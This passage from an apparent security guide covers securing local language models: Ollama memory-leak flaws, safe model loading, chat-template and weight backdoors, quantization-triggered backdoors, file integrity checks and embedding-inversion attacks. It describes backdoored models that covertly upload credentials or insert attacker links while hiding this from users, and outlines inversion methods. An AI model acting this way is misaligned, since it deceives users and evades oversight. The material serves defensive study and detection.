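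A second entry, CVE-2026-5757, describes what looks like the same problem. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (22 April 2026) credits a different researcher, Jeremy Brown, and explains that Ollama used the declared number of elements without checking it, read beyond the buffer during quantization and wrote the result into a new model. CERT/CC couldn't reach Ollama's developers and knew of no patch.

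The 0.17.1 fix adds the kind of check that CERT/CC recommended, so it probably stops the leak in both reports, though nobody has confirmed this publicly. CERT/CC also mentions writing outside the buffer, which is not in the description of CVE-2026-7482, so there could be a separate flaw. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026), lists only version 0.13.5 as affected, possibly because that is the version Brown tested, and gives no fixed version. Sharma (2026) opened a ticket for the flaw in Red Hat's bug tracker in July, and the ticket still listed no fixed version in mid-August.

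A defender can therefore treat CVE-2026-7482 as fixed from Ollama version 0.17.1 and CVE-2026-5757 as probably fixed but unconfirmed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5757* recommends limiting network access to Ollama, and this is sensible for both vulnerabilities.

### Exposed servers and ordinary laptops

Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 in a snapshot on 4 July 2026. The difference could come from different counting methods, changes over time, or both. Neither figure measures how many servers still ran a vulnerable version.

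An ordinary laptop with Ollama's default setting isn't in either group. Cyera writes that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, but OSV's record, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* and Ollama's documentation contradict this. A port forwarded from a container, or a tunnel someone opened for a demonstration and forgot to close, can still expose a laptop by accident.

On a laptop with the default setting, the attacker needs another way to send the three requests, such as malware or a web page that the user has allowed to contact Ollama. Malware running as the user gains little from the leak, because it can already read the session logs and many of the tokens. The leak matters more on a shared computer, where a program running under one account could get another person's prompts through Ollama.

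A user could also download and convert a malicious GGUF file with no attacker on the machine. The leaked memory would be stored in a new model on the user's disk, and the attacker would get it only if someone uploaded or shared that model.

### Opening a model file more safely

A data-only format such as safetensors is the best choice if the publisher offers one. Many repositories contain both safetensors and pickle versions of the same model, because publishers keep the older pickle file for compatibility. Downloading the whole repository includes the pickle file, so users should download only the safetensors version or delete the pickle file afterward.

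If a model is available only as a pickle file, the next option is a restricted loader. With PyTorch, this means using version 2.6 or later and checking that the library loading the model doesn't turn the restriction off. When the loader rejects a model, the user can approve only the function named in the error, after finding out what it does. Turning off the restriction entirely would give the file access to every other function too.

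Scanning helps decide whether a rejected file is worth further attention. A file the scanner couldn't read should count as unchecked. A company that uses DITTO with a remote language model also needs to consider confidentiality, since part of the record from each file goes to the model's provider.

If a pickle file still needs unrestricted loading, the company should load it in an isolated virtual machine or container with no network access, no tokens and no access to the user's files. The company can convert the weights to safetensors there and copy only the new file out. It should then delete the virtual machine or container, because the pickle file may have changed it. Conversion removes the pickle instructions but not any harmful behaviour in the weights, and a publisher's signature doesn't rule out such behaviour either.

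A company that uses data-only files still needs an up-to-date runtime. For Ollama, that means version 0.17.1 or later, preferably the current release. On Windows, the company should install the update by hand because researchers have found flaws in the automatic updater. It should then restart Ollama, because the old version stays in memory until the restart. If an older version was reachable from a network, the company should also replace any tokens that Ollama could have held because, according to NewMaxx, the attack causes no crash and leaves no error in Ollama's log.

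## Detecting changes to a model file that alter the model's behaviour

A data-only format and an up-to-date runtime protect the software that loads a model, but an attacker can still change the model's behaviour by editing its chat template or weights. The altered file loads normally because it contains no foreign code and doesn't exploit flaws like those in pickle files and parsers. If an agent uses the model, the change can lead to a harmful tool call.

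### How an altered chat template works

A language model receives a conversation as one long text. The chat template builds this text and marks which parts come from the user, the model and the system instructions. Models learn to give system instructions the most weight. Chat templates in GGUF model files are written in the Jinja2 language, and the runtime executes them before every answer. Legitimate templates contain conditions, for example to format tool calls, so an extra condition doesn't look out of place.

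Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe an attacker who downloads a GGUF file, edits its template and uploads the result to a public site. The weights stay the same. Let m be the conversation, u the user's latest message and T(m) the text that the original template produces. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π. The altered template T′ then works as follows:

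- If u contains τ, T′(m) = π + T(m).
- Otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

The plus sign means the template puts π at the start of the text as a system instruction. Until the trigger phrase appears, the model receives the same text as before.

Ordinary tests of the model's answers can't reveal an altered template unless a test prompt contains the trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains it, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including it (1 − 0.9999^1000). Reading the template is far more effective, although the attack adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. A sandbox doesn't help, because the altered template uses only ordinary Jinja2 functions.

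### What the hidden instruction achieved

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers.

With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. The trigger alone, or the altered template alone, changed this average by less than two percentage points. Together they reduced accuracy to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent, for example naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. Accuracy with both varied a lot between models, from 0.2% for Llama-3.1-70B to 67.6% for Qwen3-4B.

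The researchers repeated the test on three of the models, running them in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. With the trigger present, accuracy stayed between 2% and 10% in all four, so changing the runtime offers no protection.

They also tested three models as agents on two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the agent does office tasks such as banking and travel booking, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. In Agent Security Bench, an attack succeeds if the agent uses a tool that the attacker added. The table gives success rates with the altered template.

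| Model | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.8% or less | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% or less | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% or less | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

Attacks on Qwen3-8B had a low success rate on AgentDojo, but this doesn't mean that the model recognised them. In about 46% of the failed attacks, the model reasoned only about the user's task. In 28% it ran out of text tokens before acting, and in 15% it copied the attacker's account number wrongly. A simpler hidden instruction might well have worked more often.

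The benchmarks' defences against prompt injection did little, because they protect against text that comes from tools or users, and this instruction comes with the system's own text. One defence did reduce the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B on Agent Security Bench from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

In a more realistic test, the researchers put an altered template in CodeScout-14B, a model for the coding agent OpenHands. The trigger was "make it production ready", which a developer could easily type. The agent did the requested work but also inserted a link to the attacker's script in the web application it was building, and didn't mention the link in its explanation. When someone opened the application, the script stole a token that gave access to the developer's coding environment. In five runs without the trigger, the generated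 files contained nothing unusual.

The user doesn't have to type the trigger. In a test with a web-browsing agent, the trigger was the appearance of a card number field and a security code field on a checkout page. The agent sent the test card's details to the researchers' server in all four runs that reached the checkout.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, and its scanners raised no warning. Those scanners check for malware, unsafe pickle instructions and known flaws in file formats, and the template contained none of these. Hugging Face told the researchers in June 2025 that it did not consider this a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running local models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

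A different kind of scanner could look in the template for a condition on the user's words followed by a new system instruction. Fogel (2026) reports in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that the security company Pillar has released an open-source template scanner that looks for unexpected conditions and hidden instructions. Such a scanner is useful as a first check, but an attacker who expects it can disguise the trigger or spread the logic across the template. Comparing the template with the publisher's original is harder to evade because any addition shows up as a difference.

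### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker who trains the model can put the same kind of condition in its weights. The weights are billions of numbers, so there is no suspicious text to read.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor by fine-tuning a model (continuing its training on new examples). The examples were pairs of conversations in which an agent ran shell commands. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The agent's reply never mentioned the upload, so the model learned not to mention it either.

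The backdoored models made the upload in at least 99.6% of requests with a 2026 date and at most 0.6% of the others. In the main tests, none of their replies revealed the upload. Four safety and factuality benchmarks couldn't reliably distinguish them from a clean model given the same training without the malicious examples. This is unsurprising, because the benchmarks measure average behaviour and the backdoor is almost always inactive.

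The attack needs little data. Across 161 training runs, fewer than 750 malicious examples never produced a working backdoor, but about 1,000 often did. Adding more clean examples didn't prevent it.

Pallakonda and colleagues found three ways to detect the backdoor:

- A monitor that checked each tool call before it ran caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. It needs no access to the weights. All the malicious calls contained the same command, however, so the result says little about other attacks.
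- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made the backdoor leak. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored models attempted the upload in 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while the clean model never did in 12,000 trials.
- Comparing the weights with those of the base model showed that the backdoored models had changed 1.5 to 2.2 times as much as the clean one. To use this method, a defender has to train a clean model with the same recipe, which is realistic for a large model-sharing site but not for most companies.

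The temperature test is the most practical of these before deployment. If a backdoor leaks in 2% of requests, 150 independent requests have a 95% chance of revealing it. But the researchers knew which command to search for. A defender who doesn't know the command would have to recognise a harmful call among a lot of strange output.

Another approach is to search for the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that first gives the model special markers from its chat template. This can make a backdoored model repeat parts of its training data, including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious phrases and tests how each one affects the model. A real trigger tends to attract most of the model's attention and make its output much more predictable, and even part of a trigger often activates the backdoor.

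*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a test of backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the true rate could be as high as 25% at 95% confidence.

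A scanner can also give a useful warning without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model with a backdoor whose trigger was related to deployment. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them activated the backdoor. An analyst could use those phrases to choose further tests.

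None of these methods can prove that an unknown model is safe. If a detector finds something, that is a good reason to reject the model, but a clean result is only weak evidence of safety.

### Backdoors that quantization switches on

Most local models are quantized versions of a larger original. An attacker can build a model that behaves well at its original precision and badly after quantization, even if the person who quantizes it is honest.

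The attack relies on rounding. Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two different originals can produce the same quantized model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, explain how an attacker uses this:

1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave.
2. For each weight, the attacker calculates the range of values that round to the same number. For a weight that rounds to 0.3, this is roughly 0.25 to 0.35.
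3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, but keeps every weight within its range.

The finished model passes tests at full precision, but quantization then rounds its weights to those of the misbehaving model. Dardini and colleagues used this method to make translation models swap words for friends with words for enemies. The models made no such swaps in tests at full precision, but after quantization the swap rate was as high as 85.02%.

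Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, applied the idea to agents. Their backdoors made the model choose the wrong tool, insert data into a tool call or recommend a particular company when a trigger phrase appeared. In six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the attacks never succeeded at full precision. After quantization, they succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases, counting the most vulnerable of three bitsandbytes formats for each model and task. The study didn't test GGUF.

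GGUF is also vulnerable. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2025) presented an attack designed for its quantization methods. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can leave the main model unchanged and instead alter an adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises a model for one task. With a common 4-bit GGUF format, one altered adapter caused the model to label 44.0% of negative financial texts as neutral, and another caused it to call the attacker's chosen function in 55.2% of targeted requests. The rates for harmless adapters were 1.7% and zero. The researchers hadn't used GGUF when they trained the malicious adapters, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the victim will quantize the model.

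Defenders can't identify the AgentQ models from weight statistics, because these match the statistics of clean models to three or four significant figures. Liu and Yan recommend comparing the model's behaviour before and after quantization. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a similar paired audit, in which the defender gives both versions the same tasks and looks for new errors in the quantized one. Some loss of accuracy is normal, so the defender has to decide in advance how many new errors are acceptable.

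A paired test works best when quantization is the only trigger or when the attack affects a whole class of ordinary inputs. It will usually miss an AgentQ backdoor unless one of the tasks contains the trigger phrase.

Some defences try to repair the model instead of detecting the backdoor. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) runs each part of the network with its original and its quantized weights on the same input, then adds a small correction that restores the main differences. Against an attack that uses a few extreme weights to distort the rounding, the full version reduced the success rate from 68.17% to 0.33%, while two older defences left it at 58.67% and 69.42%. The correction raises average memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB in the main tests. A smaller version uses 2.90 GiB and leaves a success rate of 6.92%.

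This repair looks promising, but it requires a full-precision original that behaves well, because it can't remove a backdoor that is already active there. Seo and colleagues ran their main tests on bitsandbytes formats rather than GGUF, and they didn't test the repair against backdoors designed to avoid it.

Anyone who downloads a ready-made GGUF file should test that file itself, because good benchmark scores for the full-precision original are weak evidence about the quantized copy.

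### Files that change after download

A model can also change after it has passed every test. On the example laptop, malware running as the developer can replace a file in `.ollama\models` or edit the model's template. EDR may not notice the write, so the defender needs a way to check the file itself.

A SHA-256 hash is a 256-bit number calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character in the template produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If today's hash matches the recorded one, the file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but it may already have been unsafe then.

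A matching hash doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Liu and Yan served one set of files twice, changing only the runtime's quantization setting. The model behaved normally at 16-bit precision, but its backdoor activated in every test at 4-bit precision. A useful record therefore includes the runtime's version and settings as well as the hash.

The company should keep the hash list, and the program that checks models against it, on a company server or in a folder that only administrators can change. If the list is in the same folder as the model, malware that can replace the model can also replace the list. Ollama names model files after their hashes, which has the same weakness. Recalculating the hash will catch a damaged file or a careless edit, but malware can name its replacement file after the new hash and change Ollama's record of which file to load.

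A publisher's signature partly solves this problem. The publisher signs the model file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Malware on the laptop can alter the model but can't create a valid signature for the altered version. The company still has to protect the public key and the checking program, or the malware could replace them too. A signature also shows who released the file, which a hash does not. But a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the publisher could have added one before signing.

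Signing is of little use for most GGUF downloads today. Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or a record of how they made them. Model developers usually release full-precision weights, and other people convert them. A developer's signature on the original weights wouldn't cover the converted file. A company can instead sign the copies it has approved for its own staff.

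A company also shouldn't rely on the runtime to reject an altered model. The four runtimes in the template study all ran the altered files, so they evidently didn't compare the templates with the publishers' originals. The result doesn't show whether a runtime would detect a change made after download. A defender can test this by making a harmless edit to a model's template on a test laptop, keeping the file name the same and restarting the runtime. If the model loads without an error, the company needs its own check.

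### One check from start to finish

Suppose the developer wants to use an 8-billion-parameter coding model that a volunteer has converted to a 5 GB GGUF file. The security team does most of the checking once, on a company server, and then distributes the approved file.

The team starts with the template. Fogel and colleagues provide a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and shows any lines that differ. If the publisher offers no GGUF version, the team can compare the extracted template with the one in the publisher's original repository. People often change templates to fix formatting or support another runtime, so a difference doesn't prove an attack, and someone has to read the changed lines. New conditions that depend on the user's words are especially suspicious.

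The weights are harder to compare. If the publisher offers the same GGUF file, matching hashes show that the volunteer didn't change it. If it offers only the original weights, the hashes will differ even if the volunteer was honest, because quantization changes the weights. The team could repeat the conversion, but a different software version or setting might produce a different file. It is simpler to download the publisher's original weights, convert them and discard the volunteer's copy. The team then has to trust the publisher but not the volunteer.

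The team then runs the same tasks on the original and on its new GGUF file. The tasks should resemble the developer's real work and include tool calls, and some should be run at a high temperature. The team records every tool call and looks for any that the task didn't require. It shouldn't put real credentials on the test machine.

Next, the team saves the approved template as a separate file. With the `--chat-template-file` option, the llama.cpp server uses this file instead of the template inside the GGUF file. A different runtime would need an equivalent setting, and the team should confirm that the setting replaces the embedded template.

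Finally, the team records the hashes of the model and the template, along with the runtime's version and settings. A small launcher on the laptop recalculates both hashes before it starts the runtime and stops if either differs from the recorded value. The times below are estimates for this example, not measurements.

| Step | Computer time | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the templates | A few seconds | 10 minutes if they differ |
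| Download the 16 GB original at 100 megabits per second | 21 minutes, plus conversion | Almost none |
| Run 200 tasks on both versions at 30 seconds each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour to review the differences |
| Record the hash of the 5 GB file at 500 MB per second | 10 seconds | A few minutes |
| Recheck the hash at each load | 10 seconds | None |

A ten-second wait is acceptable if the model loads once a day. It becomes annoying with Ollama's default setting, which unloads a model after five idle minutes. A developer might then load it 20 times a day and wait more than three minutes in total.

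The launcher also leaves a gap between the check and the load, during which malware could swap the file. The team can solve both problems by keeping the model, the template and the launcher in a folder that the user's programs can read but not change, and checking the files after each update rather than at each load. Malware would then need administrator rights to alter them. Malware without those rights could still start a different model or point the agent at another port, so the agent's configuration needs similar protection.

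If a hash doesn't match, the security team should keep a copy of the file and find out which program wrote to it before the developer downloads the model again. The cause may be a failed update, but it may also be deliberate tampering by a program on the laptop.

### An approved list of templates

Checking every model this carefully would be easier if someone had already approved its template. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, an average of about 575 files per template.

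At ten minutes per template, one person could read all 3,130 in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. That is too much for most companies but manageable for Hugging Face or a security vendor. The list would then need regular updates. Fogel's figure for January was about 2,600, so if the two counts are comparable, roughly 180 new templates appear each month, and reading them would take about 30 hours.

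Grouping similar templates could greatly reduce the number that need inspecting. For *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson collected data from roughly 156,000 GGUF files in January 2026. Removing duplicates and irrelevant differences left about 50 templates worth inspecting, and Hodgkinson found nothing malicious in them. The scan read only the first 20 MB or so of each file and took about ten seconds per repository. The results suggest that malicious templates were still rare about six months after Pillar first described the attack in July 2025, although they may have become more common since.

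Reviewers have to group templates carefully, because a template with one added condition can look very similar to a harmless one. An approved list should therefore contain exact hashes, even if reviewers use groups to save time. Reviewers also shouldn't treat a template's popularity as evidence of safety, since an attacker can upload the same altered template many times.

Exact hashes will cause false alarms when people customise their templates. Fogel and colleagues think this makes comparison with the publisher's original impractical on a large scale. The problem is much smaller within one company, which knows its own customised templates and can add them to the list. A company that allows 30 models needs to review at most 30 templates at first, which takes about five hours. If it also overrides the embedded templates, an unfamiliar template in a new download can't affect the model, so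 the company needs to update the list only when it approves a new model or changes a template itself.

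## Protecting cached embeddings, session logs and agent memory

Even an approved model on a laptop processes confidential text, and the programs around it keep copies. A document search tool stores passages and embeddings, while an agent writes session logs and saves facts in memory files for later sessions. These copies can remain after the originals are deleted. For example, when a developer deletes a contract, its text may still be in a search index and in the log of a session where an agent summarised it.

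### Which files hold readable text

A search tool splits each document into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,536 numbers, and the tool stores the vector. When the user asks a question, the tool computes a vector for the question, finds the closest stored vectors and gives the matching passages to the language model. The language model needs the text of those passages, so the tool has to store either the text or its location.

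AnythingLLM's document text, Claude Code's session logs and some Claude Desktop conversations are stored on disk in readable form. A thief who copies them does not need embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its vector.

A security team can check another tool by adding a document that contains a unique phrase and then searching the tool's storage folder for it. A match shows that the tool stores the text in readable form, while a failed search is weaker evidence that the text is protected, because the tool may compress its files. The team can also delete the document and search again to see whether deletion removes the text.

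Inversion matters when vectors leak without the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes companies that keep their documents and send only the vectors to a hosted database. A local tool could similarly store vectors with pointers to the original files, and someone could then copy the index without the files. Inversion can also expose deleted documents. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting search systems, cites a finding that vectors marked as deleted can stay in a common type of index, where an attacker can still invert them until someone rebuilds the index.

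### How Vec2Text works

Morris and colleagues' method, Vec2Text, is the one that later studies usually compare themselves with. Let φ be the embedding model and e the stolen vector. The attacker wants the text whose vector is most similar to e:

x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so Vec2Text improves a guess step by step:

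1. A trained model guesses a text from e.
2. The attacker runs the guess through φ to get its vector, ê.
3. A second trained model receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with the corrected text.

In one example, the original sentence gave the birth date and birthplace of the German painter Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and town. The fourth guess matched the original exactly.

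Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 text tokens long (roughly 24 words) from their embeddings, using 50 rounds of correction and a search that kept several candidates at each round. Without correction, they recovered almost none. Inexact results can also be damaging. On 32-token extracts from clinical notes with invented patient names, the method recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of the extracts exactly.

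The attacker needs access to the embedding model and a lot of training data. Morris and colleagues trained on 5 million passages, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors (GPUs). They estimated that embedding 5 million passages through OpenAI's service costs $35.

Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main test and recovered 94% of the texts. They also tried the method on leaked passwords, using an attack model not trained for this purpose, and recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. Indexing a one-line note that contains a password is therefore risky, even if the index holds only vectors.

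The attack also works on newer commercial embedding models. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text for two of them and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general prompts and 9.8% of code snippets, ignoring capitalisation. The rates for Mistral's model were 31.6%, 18.5% and 7.0%. The health prompts may have been easier because many use stock phrases. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five GPUs. Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds of correction and a narrower search, so these rates don't show that newer embedding models are safer than those from 2023.

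### Attacks that need less preparation

ALGEN, an attack by Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, replaces the millions of training passages with about 1,000. The attacker first trains a text generator on public text, using vectors from an embedding model of their own. This takes about three hours on one GPU. The attacker then needs some passages together with the victim's vectors for them. Let E_V contain those vectors and E_A the attacker's own vectors for the same passages, with one row per passage. The attacker looks for a matrix W that makes E_V W as close as possible to E_A:

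W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

Multiplying a stolen vector by W converts it into a form that the attacker's generator can decode. Chen and colleagues evaluated the reconstructions with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original's word sequence they contain, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46, depending on the embedding model, compared with 7 for random vectors. With a single leaked pair, the attack scored about 10, which is barely better than random, though Chen and colleagues describe it as partially successful.

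Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs. In this attack, by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, a language model writes candidate texts one text token at a time. The attacker's own embedding model computes their vectors, and a matrix W converts these to the victim's format for comparison with the stolen vector. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's embedding model and uses the results to improve W. If E contains the attacker's vectors for every candidate sent so far and Ẽ the victim's vectors for the same candidates, the formula is:

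W = (Eᵀ E + λI)⁻¹ Eᵀ Ẽ

This is ridge regression. It resembles ALGEN's formula but converts vectors in the opposite direction and adds the term λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is 0.1. The term is needed because EᵀE alone has no inverse when the first step provides only 150 examples, far fewer than the number of entries in each vector.

Zero2Text used about 2,180 queries per text. On texts of up to 32 tokens, it scored about 26 on ROUGE-L against two OpenAI models. ALGEN scored 14 to 15 in the same test, where its 1,000 pairs came from a different kind of text than the targets. An attacker using ALGEN therefore needs pairs that resemble the stolen material.

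*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSInvert, which checks every candidate text with the real embedding model instead of using the matrix. It keeps 30 partial texts, tries 30 likely next tokens for each, and retains the 30 results whose vectors are closest to the stolen one. After several such searches, a correction model combines the best attempts. The same correction model works for different embedding models, and training it took ten minutes. Reconstructions of 32-token texts scored 50 to 60 on token F1, which measures word overlap regardless of order. Each text took 90 seconds on one GPU.

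Zhang and colleagues also inverted embeddings of emails from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became public. GPT-4 judged that between 82% and 92% of the reconstructions leaked at least some information, which is a low bar. Still, one garbled reconstruction correctly mentioned St. Lucie and a picture that was making money.

With these settings, ZSInvert checks up to 900 candidates for each text token, or about 29,000 in one pass over a 32-token text. The test on texts of that length used nine rounds of search, or roughly 260,000 candidates per text. A commercial provider might notice or limit so many queries. If the search tool uses a freely available embedding model, the attacker can run a copy and nobody else will see the queries.

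Masked diffusion needs the embedding model only during training. It starts with every token hidden, then fills in all the positions together over several passes, guided by the stolen vector. In *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Xiao (2026) trained this method on 2 million texts and reported that it got 81.3% of tokens right in 32-token texts. This is a much weaker result than recovering 81.3% of the texts exactly. If the errors were independent, only about 0.1% of the texts would be entirely correct (0.813^32), though real errors probably cluster.

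*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) finds that all the reconstruction attacks it compares require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and their embeddings. The vec2vec method, from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), needs neither. It translates vectors from an unknown model into the format of a known one, and it learns the translation without any matching texts. During training, translated vectors have to resemble real vectors from the known model, keep their distances from one another and return to their starting point when translated back. The attacker can then apply an existing inversion method to the translated vectors. In a test on 50 Enron emails, this revealed some information about up to 80% of them, depending on the pair of models.

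| Method | What the attacker needs besides the vector | Text length | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Access to the embedding model; millions of training passages | 32 text tokens | 92% exact |
| ALGEN | About 1,000 passages with their vectors | Sentences | ROUGE-L of 38–46 |
| Zero2Text | About 2,180 queries to the embedding model per text | Up to 32 text tokens | ROUGE-L of 19–26 |
| ZSInvert | Roughly 260,000 queries to the embedding model per text | 32 text tokens | Token F1 of 50–60 |
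| Masked diffusion | The embedding model, to prepare 2 million training texts | 32 text tokens | 81.3% of text tokens |
| vec2vec | Tens of thousands of other vectors from the same model | 64 text tokens in training | Some information from up to 80% of emails |

The studies used different measures and texts, so the last column doesn't rank the methods.

### Passages of several hundred text tokens

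Search tools often store passages of several hundred text tokens, and exact recovery becomes rare well before that length. For one OpenAI model, Vec2Text's exact recovery rate fell from 60.9% at 32 text tokens to 8.0% at about 81. On 128-token news texts, its token F1 score was 51.5, but Seputis and colleagues got only 36.4 when they repeated the test. Some of the token overlap that F1 measures presumably comes from common words. ZSInvert is less accurate than Vec2Text on short texts, but its score stayed near 50 from 16 to 128 text tokens.

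None of these tests went beyond 128 text tokens. The closest evidence for longer passages comes from *Rep2Text* (2025), which reconstructs text from a language model's internal state instead of a search vector. Its word-overlap score fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at both 128 and 256, and its score for identifying the topic was 0.68 at 256. A stolen vector for a long passage will therefore probably reveal the subject and perhaps some names, but rarely a whole sentence or an access key.

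Defenders shouldn't assume that long passages will stay hard to recover from embeddings. Each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a 500-token passage needs at most 7,500 bits. A vector of 768 four-byte numbers has 24,576 bits, enough for the whole passage. Embedding models aren't trained to preserve every word, but better attacks may still recover more than current ones do. An index may also contain titles, chat messages and one-line notes, which are short enough for current attacks to recover.

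### What a thief could do with 10,000 vectors

An index of 10,000 passages, each with a vector of 768 four-byte numbers, takes up about 31 MB. Uploading it at 20 megabits per second takes about 12 seconds, so a user would be unlikely to notice. The text itself takes up only about 12 MB, assuming 300 text tokens per passage and four characters per token, so a thief who can reach both has little reason to take the vectors.

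If only the vectors are available, inverting all of them with ZSInvert would take about 250 hours on one GPU, at 90 seconds per vector. Zero2Text would send about 139 million text tokens to the embedding model, which would cost $14 at the 2023 price given by Morris and colleagues. Both estimates are based on figures for short texts, and longer passages would take longer with ZSInvert and cost more with Zero2Text.

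A thief with access to the embedding model can compute a vector for "salary negotiations", find the closest stolen vectors as the search tool does, and invert only those. Inverting 100 vectors with ZSInvert takes two and a half hours.

Vec2vec would probably fail here. With 50,000 vectors from the unknown model, it matched 81% of translated vectors to the right counterpart, but with 10,000 it matched only 1%. That failure would offer little protection if the thief also copied the search tool's settings, which may name the embedding model.

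### Session logs and memory files

An attacker who reads the session logs gets the exact text without any of this work. For example, the developer might ask Claude Code to find out why a payment test fails. The agent reads a configuration file that contains a database password, runs a query that prints some customer records, and suggests a fix. The log now contains the password and the records. Even if the developer moves the password to a secure store the next day, the old copy stays in the log.

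The log also gives context, such as which server the password is for and which commands work there. Without the log, an intruder would have to explore the network to learn this and might trigger an alert. Logs are small, so they are easy to steal. A session of 200,000 text tokens is about 0.8 MB of plain text.

Memory files are much shorter but can be just as useful, because agents save information in them for later use. A `MEMORY.md` file might list server names, test accounts and the steps for releasing software. The next section describes a case in which an infostealer took such files from a user of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Separately, an attacker who can write to a memory file can plant instructions in it.

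A company can find out how much its logs expose by running a secret scanner on them, which looks for text in the format of known tokens and keys. The scanner will miss customer records and most ordinary passwords. The company should replace any working token it finds, because deleting the log doesn't help if someone has already copied it.

### Adding noise to the vectors

Some defences change the vectors so they are harder to invert but still work for search. The simplest adds a small random number to each component, e′ = e + λε, where ε is standard normal noise and λ sets its strength. The table compares this with quantization, which here means storing each number in one byte instead of four. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the reconstructed text shares with the original.

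| Defence | Attack | Effect on recovery | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, λ = 0.01 | Vec2Text | BLEU falls to 13% of its original value | Search quality falls by 2% |
| Noise, λ = 0.01 | ZSInvert | Token F1 changes from 54.4 to 53.8 | Same noise level as above |
| Noise, λ = 0.05 | ALGEN | ROUGE-L falls from 38.2 to 20.6 | Classification accuracy falls from 74.5% to 49.5% |
| 8-bit quantization | Vec2Text | BLEU falls from 59.1 to 19.0 | No measurable change in search quality |

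Noise at λ = 0.01 stops Vec2Text because that attack was trained on clean vectors. ZSInvert only searches for texts whose vectors point in roughly the right direction. Search tools also rely on that rough direction, so noise that still lets them work won't stop ZSInvert.

The useful range of λ is narrow. For a vector of length 1 with d components, the cosine similarity between the original and the noisy version is about 1/√(1 + dλ²). With 768 components, the similarity is 0.96 at λ = 0.01 but only 0.34 at λ = 0.1, where search quality falls almost to zero.

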